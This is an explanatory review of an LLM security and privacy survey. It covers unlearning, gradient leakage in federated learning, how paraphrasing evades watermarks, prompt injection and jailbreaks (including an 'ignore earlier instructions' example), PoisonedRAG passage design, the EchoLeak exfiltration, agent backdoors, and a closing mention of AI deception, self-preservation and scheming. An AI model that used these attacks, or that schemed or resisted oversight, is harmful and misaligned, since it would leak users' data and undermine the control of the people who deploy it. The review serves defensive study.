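The June 2024 survey closes with three research directions. One is machine unlearning, which would let a developer remove someone's data from a model after training, for instance when that person invokes the right to erasure in European data protection law. Wang and colleagues see three difficulties. A single record contributes so little to a large model that its influence is hard to isolate, removing it can damage the model's other abilities, and researchers have few ways to verify that the removal worked.

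In the survey's main example, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. They trained it to replace details from the books with generic ones. Afterwards the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and named his two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon".

Other researchers soon found that the altered model still contained the knowledge. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), it correctly named Accio as the spell that summons objects. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes the even simpler method of asking in Russian. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) automated the search for prompts that expose knowledge that unlearning left behind. Its scoring counts only details peculiar to the seven original books, which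 excludes invented details such as a throne room.

Verification now looks like the hardest of the three difficulties. The survey suggests testing an unlearned model with data extraction attacks, but a failed attack proves only that those prompts didn't work. Liu and colleagues found that memorised text can survive ordinary safety training. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 405B reproduced almost nothing from the books they tested, yet fine-tuning it on Murakami's work brought back most of what the original model had memorised. Retraining a model without the record would ensure the model hadn't learned from it, but no developer could afford to do that for every request.

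### Federated learning

In federated learning, each organisation trains a shared model on its own text and sends out only the resulting updates, which are then combined. Hospitals, for example, could tune a model together without exchanging patient notes. Wang and colleagues report that, for large models, researchers use the method mainly for fine-tuning, because pre-training would take too much computing and communication.

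The updates can still reveal the text, because each organisation calculates them from it. Many models have a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and a gradient changes only the rows for tokens in the input. An attacker who sees the gradient can therefore list the words in a hospital's note.

To recover the order of the words, the attacker guesses a text, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the observed one. One attack in the survey uses a second language model to favour guesses that read like natural sentences. Large batches make this harder because they mix many texts in one gradient. Clipping the updates and adding noise, as in differential privacy, gives stronger protection but lowers the model's quality.

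Federated learning is in everyday use for much smaller models. Google, for example, has combined it with differential privacy to train the models that predict words in Gboard, its phone keyboard.

### Watermarks

A watermark helps people establish where a text or a model came from, but it doesn't keep anything private. Some owners use a backdoor as a fingerprint for the model itself, though the survey mostly discusses marks in the generated text.

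The best-known method, by John Kirchenbauer and others in 2023, uses a secret key and the preceding token to randomly divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model generates each new token. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

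If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. The test measures how far the actual count G exceeds this:

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is on the green list, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green tokens by chance. A text with 140 would have a z-score of 40/√50, or about 5.7. Unmarked text would score this high roughly once in a hundred million cases. The test is weaker where the model has little choice of words, as in computer code or a memorised passage.

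Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark. Replacing a word removes one token from the count and changes the lists used for the next token. Suppose a rewrite leaves only a quarter of the tokens with their original bias towards green, and the rest are green half the time. The expected count falls from 140 to 110, and z falls to 1.4, which is too low to indicate a watermark. A longer text can still reveal the watermark, because z grows with the square root of the length. With the same share of green tokens, a text of 1,600 tokens would give a z of 4. The survey mentions paraphrasing only as a threat to a cruder watermark that replaces ordinary spaces with unusual ones.

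Watermarks have moved into commercial use since the survey's June 2024 version. Google adds one called SynthID to text from its Gemini chatbot, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a form that software can detect. A watermark can show that a text came from a particular company's model, but text without one may still be machine-generated, since anyone can run an open model without adding a watermark.

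## Hostile instructions to chatbots, retrieval systems and agents

An attacker can also manipulate the text a model reads in use, without tampering with its training. Wang and colleagues describe two such attacks, prompt injection and jailbreaks, and illustrate injection with a translation program. The program's owner has told the model to translate English into French. A user types a greeting, then tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and return a fixed apology in English. The model follows the user's instruction instead of the owner's and returns the apology.

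In the jailbreak example, the model refuses to tell a user how to rob a bank, but answers when the user puts the same question inside a carefully worded prompt. The prompt gets past a guardrail without changing the model's task, which is still to answer a question.

Wang and colleagues blur the distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking by stating that both attacks get past guardrails to produce harmful content. An injected instruction can also produce something harmless that no guardrail forbids, such as an apology in the wrong language. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, object to surveys that list the two attacks side by side, because injection is a technique and jailbreaking is a goal. An attacker could use an injected instruction to jailbreak a model or to make it reveal its hidden prompt.

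*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user defying the model's developer, and an injection as a third party defying the user. The survey's translation example doesn't meet this definition of injection because it involves only an owner and a user.

### Jailbreaks and guardrails

Wang and colleagues sort jailbreaks by the number of messages they take. In a single message, an attacker might write the request in cipher, add text found by an automated search, or ask the model to play a character. Over several messages, an attacker can split a harmful task into steps and lead the model through them one at a time.

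Li and Fung repeat an explanation that some jailbreaks work by making a model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be harmless. Others work by using an encoding or obscure dialect that the model learned in pre-training but that its safety training didn't cover.

Some of the automated searches need the model's weights, but in the survey's threat model an attacker at deployment can only send prompts. Such an attacker can still run the search on an open model, and the resulting text often works on commercial models too.

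The survey groups the defences by where they act. Output filters look for forbidden keywords or meanings, and some companies have a second language model judge the answer. Wang and colleagues warn that a filter is limited by its training data. Other defences change the prompt before the model reads it, for instance by paraphrasing it or altering random characters in several copies and comparing the results. These changes tend to break the odd strings that automated searches produce, but a role-playing request should still work after being paraphrased.

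Safety training changes the model itself. In one surveyed study, researchers made a Llama model more robust by adding safety examples equal to about 3% of its training data. Training directly on attacks can make a model forget other things it has learned.

Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them. Nasr and colleagues broke 12, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

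Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters on both the prompt and the answer that have worked much better. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing what the model may and may not discuss, used its model Claude to generate thousands of examples based on it, and trained the filters on them. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

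Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours trying. Four passed all eight, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

In the successor system, one filter reads the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Running this filter on every conversation would take a lot of computation, so a much lighter test first screens the model's internal activations and passes on only suspicious exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation required and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers spent 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts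 and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, which Cunningham et al. (2026) define in *Constitutional Classifiers++* as an attack that produces answers to all eight questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

These filters screen for a short list of dangerous subjects, such as instructions for making weapons. They would do little to stop a message from tricking the furniture retailer's assistant into issuing a refund, because refunds are not on that list.

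### False passages in a document collection

A false passage that a supplier plants in the retailer's manuals works only if the search software retrieves it and it then changes the model's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built an attack around these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG*.

Search software of this kind converts the question Q and each passage T into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are:

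S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g are the networks that do the converting. The software gives the model the k passages with the highest scores. Zou and colleagues wrote each planted passage in two parts, one to resemble the expected question and one to state the false answer. They assumed an attacker who can't see the collection or query the model.

In their comparisons, the attack worked best when the planted passages both repeated the question and included the false statement. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, passages that only repeated the question always reached the model, but the model gave the false answer just 3% of the time. With the false statement alone, about half the passages reached the model, and the attack worked on 69% of questions. With both parts, it worked on 97%.

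The table shows results for 100 questions from each of three collections, with five planted passages per question. The main tests used Google's PaLM 2 model.

| Question set | Passages in the collection | Success rate | After rephrasing the question | Against an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 87% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 79% | 52% |

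The setting favoured the attacker in one respect, because the software retrieved only five passages per question and the five planted ones could crowd out everything else. When it retrieved 50 for HotpotQA, the planted passages made up only about a tenth of what the model read, yet the attack still succeeded 41% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs just one passage per question. The questions in PoisonedRAG had short factual answers, so the figures are weak evidence about requests for advice or a summary.

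The agent was harder to fool. It searched the collection in several steps and wrote its own queries, which may have matched the planted wording less closely.

The June 2024 survey suggests three defences that these experiments help to assess. The first is to delete passages with high perplexity, but Zou and colleagues found that this would also remove many genuine passages, because GPT-4 had written the false statements in fluent English. The second is to rewrite the question before searching, which lowered the attack's success rate by only 6 to 12 percentage points. The third is to add more clean text, but the software ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so extra text on other subjects doesn't displace a planted passage. The attack worked at least 94% of the time against a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

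Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their RAG defences work only in theory and that "a systematic evaluation is lacking". They acknowledge the same about protecting the documents from theft.

### The attacker who never uses the system

The planted passages contained false information but no commands. A supplier could also put a command in the manual, and anyone else could put one in an email to the retailer or on a web page that its assistant reads. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no account with the retailer and never sees the chat window.

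The survey's threat models do not include this person. In them, the user is the only attacker at deployment, and agents face malicious users and other malicious agents. The contributor to a RAG collection is the closest match, but the revised overview of deployment omits that party.

Wang and colleagues cite *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), in which Kai Greshake and others described indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. However, Wang and colleagues cite it for the claim that many applications give "malicious users" an opportunity to inject instructions, whereas the user is the victim in Greshake's attacks.

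This omission matters more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot that follows instructions in a hostile web page gives its user a bad answer, but an agent can act on them with the user's permissions. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email together with internal documents and could send confidential data to the outsider's server without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

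Screening users would not have stopped this attack, since the employee was honest and asked an ordinary question. The survey proposes one relevant defence, adding explanatory text before and after external commands. Nasr and colleagues tested two methods built on a similar idea. One uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

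The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will find a complete fix for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares the problem with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, such as one for a customer's name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it processes everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Li and Fung call the two attacks conceptually similar, and they do look alike from the attacker's side, but the remedy for SQL injection isn't available for prompt injection.

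David C therefore advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software. One rule, taken from an online discussion, is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The retailer's assistant could then summarise a supplier's email but not issue a refund while doing so. If a business can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

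*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and others, puts this approach into practice with CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the facts the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before every action. A command in an email can't add a step, because the first model writes the program before the second model reads the email.

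On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of them with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the extracted facts are true. If the supplier's manual gives a false returns period, CaMeL may pass it on to the customer, so attacks like PoisonedRAG remain possible.

Newer surveys have begun to give outside text its own category. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) groups hostile web pages and tool results under "External Interaction Attacks", along with tools that have misleading descriptions. For example, an attacker might publish a plug-in with a flattering description and fake reviews so that an agent chooses it over a trustworthy one.

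### Agents that leak data or corrupt each other

Wang and colleagues identify two ways agents can expose private information. An agent may store its conversations, and a later user may get the agent to reveal them. In a system with several agents, one may also pass data to another that isn't permitted to see it. They give the example of a health service with separate agents for collecting data, analysing it, writing reports and talking to patients. An attacker who controls the patient-facing agent might reach records held by the others. Such exchanges are hard to notice because people don't read most of the messages between agents.

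The survey also describes three kinds of backdoor in agents. They differ in where the trigger appears or in what the backdoor changes:

| Backdoor | What happens | Example at the furniture retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Query attack | The user's request contains the trigger | A customer types a code phrase and the agent sends out scam messages |
| Observation attack | Something the agent reads during the task contains the trigger | A product page contains the phrase and the agent orders from the wrong supplier |
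| Thought attack | The backdoor changes an intermediate step and leaves the rest alone | The agent translates a message correctly but always through the attacker's chosen service |

A thought attack would be hard to detect by checking results, since the customer still gets a good translation. An observation attack resembles indirect injection because a web page can trigger it, but unlike injection, it requires someone to have trained the backdoor into the model.

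The survey recommends protecting privacy by hiding personal details in stored conversations, giving each agent its own access permissions, and monitoring what agents send. Permissions seem the most dependable of these, since they still work after an attacker has manipulated the model. For security, Wang and colleagues suggest filters to detect malicious agents and tighter control of any agent that directs others. They concede that "comprehensive research is lacking" on the privacy measures and say the same of the security measures. They add that existing methods for removing backdoors work on language models but not on agents.

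*The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later survey from the same group, partly fills the gap in measurement. It reports a test of 16 agents on 2,000 cases in which none scored above 60% for safety and some scored below 20%. In another test, agents averaged 38.5%. Both tests show how often agents behave unsafely, but not how well the recommended defences work.

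He and colleagues also divide threats into those that agents inherit from language models and those that depend on an agent's tools, knowledge and reasoning. They consider the effects on people, the environment and other agents. Unlike the earlier survey, theirs counts hallucination and misunderstanding as threats, so it covers some harm that nobody intends.

### Harm without an attacker

The survey describes a "domino effect" in which a malicious agent sends harmful content to other agents, which then start to behave badly too. Wang and colleagues assume that someone made the first agent malicious, for example by planting a backdoor or changing its assigned role. Their defences rely on this assumption, because a filter that looks for malicious agents can't help if no agent is malicious.

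Bad behaviour could also spread among agents that nobody has tampered with. Suppose one of the retailer's agents starts approving refunds without checking the receipts, and a second agent reads its records and copies the shortcut. A filter for malicious agents would find none, and removing the first agent would not stop the second. Limiting what agents can see of each other's work might help, but it would also make cooperation harder.

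Single agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In the test where agents averaged 38.5% for safety, He and colleagues list failures that include overlooking permissions, mishandling tools and missing risks that the task didn't spell out. They warn that such failures could leak sensitive information or lead to unintended harmful actions. The June 2024 survey begins each threat model by naming a malicious party, so its threat models don't cover agents that make dangerous mistakes on their own.

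Li and Fung's survey has a separate category for risks that arise from the agent itself. These include goals that differ from the user's, deception, attempts at self-preservation, and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Li and Fung criticise earlier surveys for largely overlooking these risks, and warn that some of these traits may persist through safety training.
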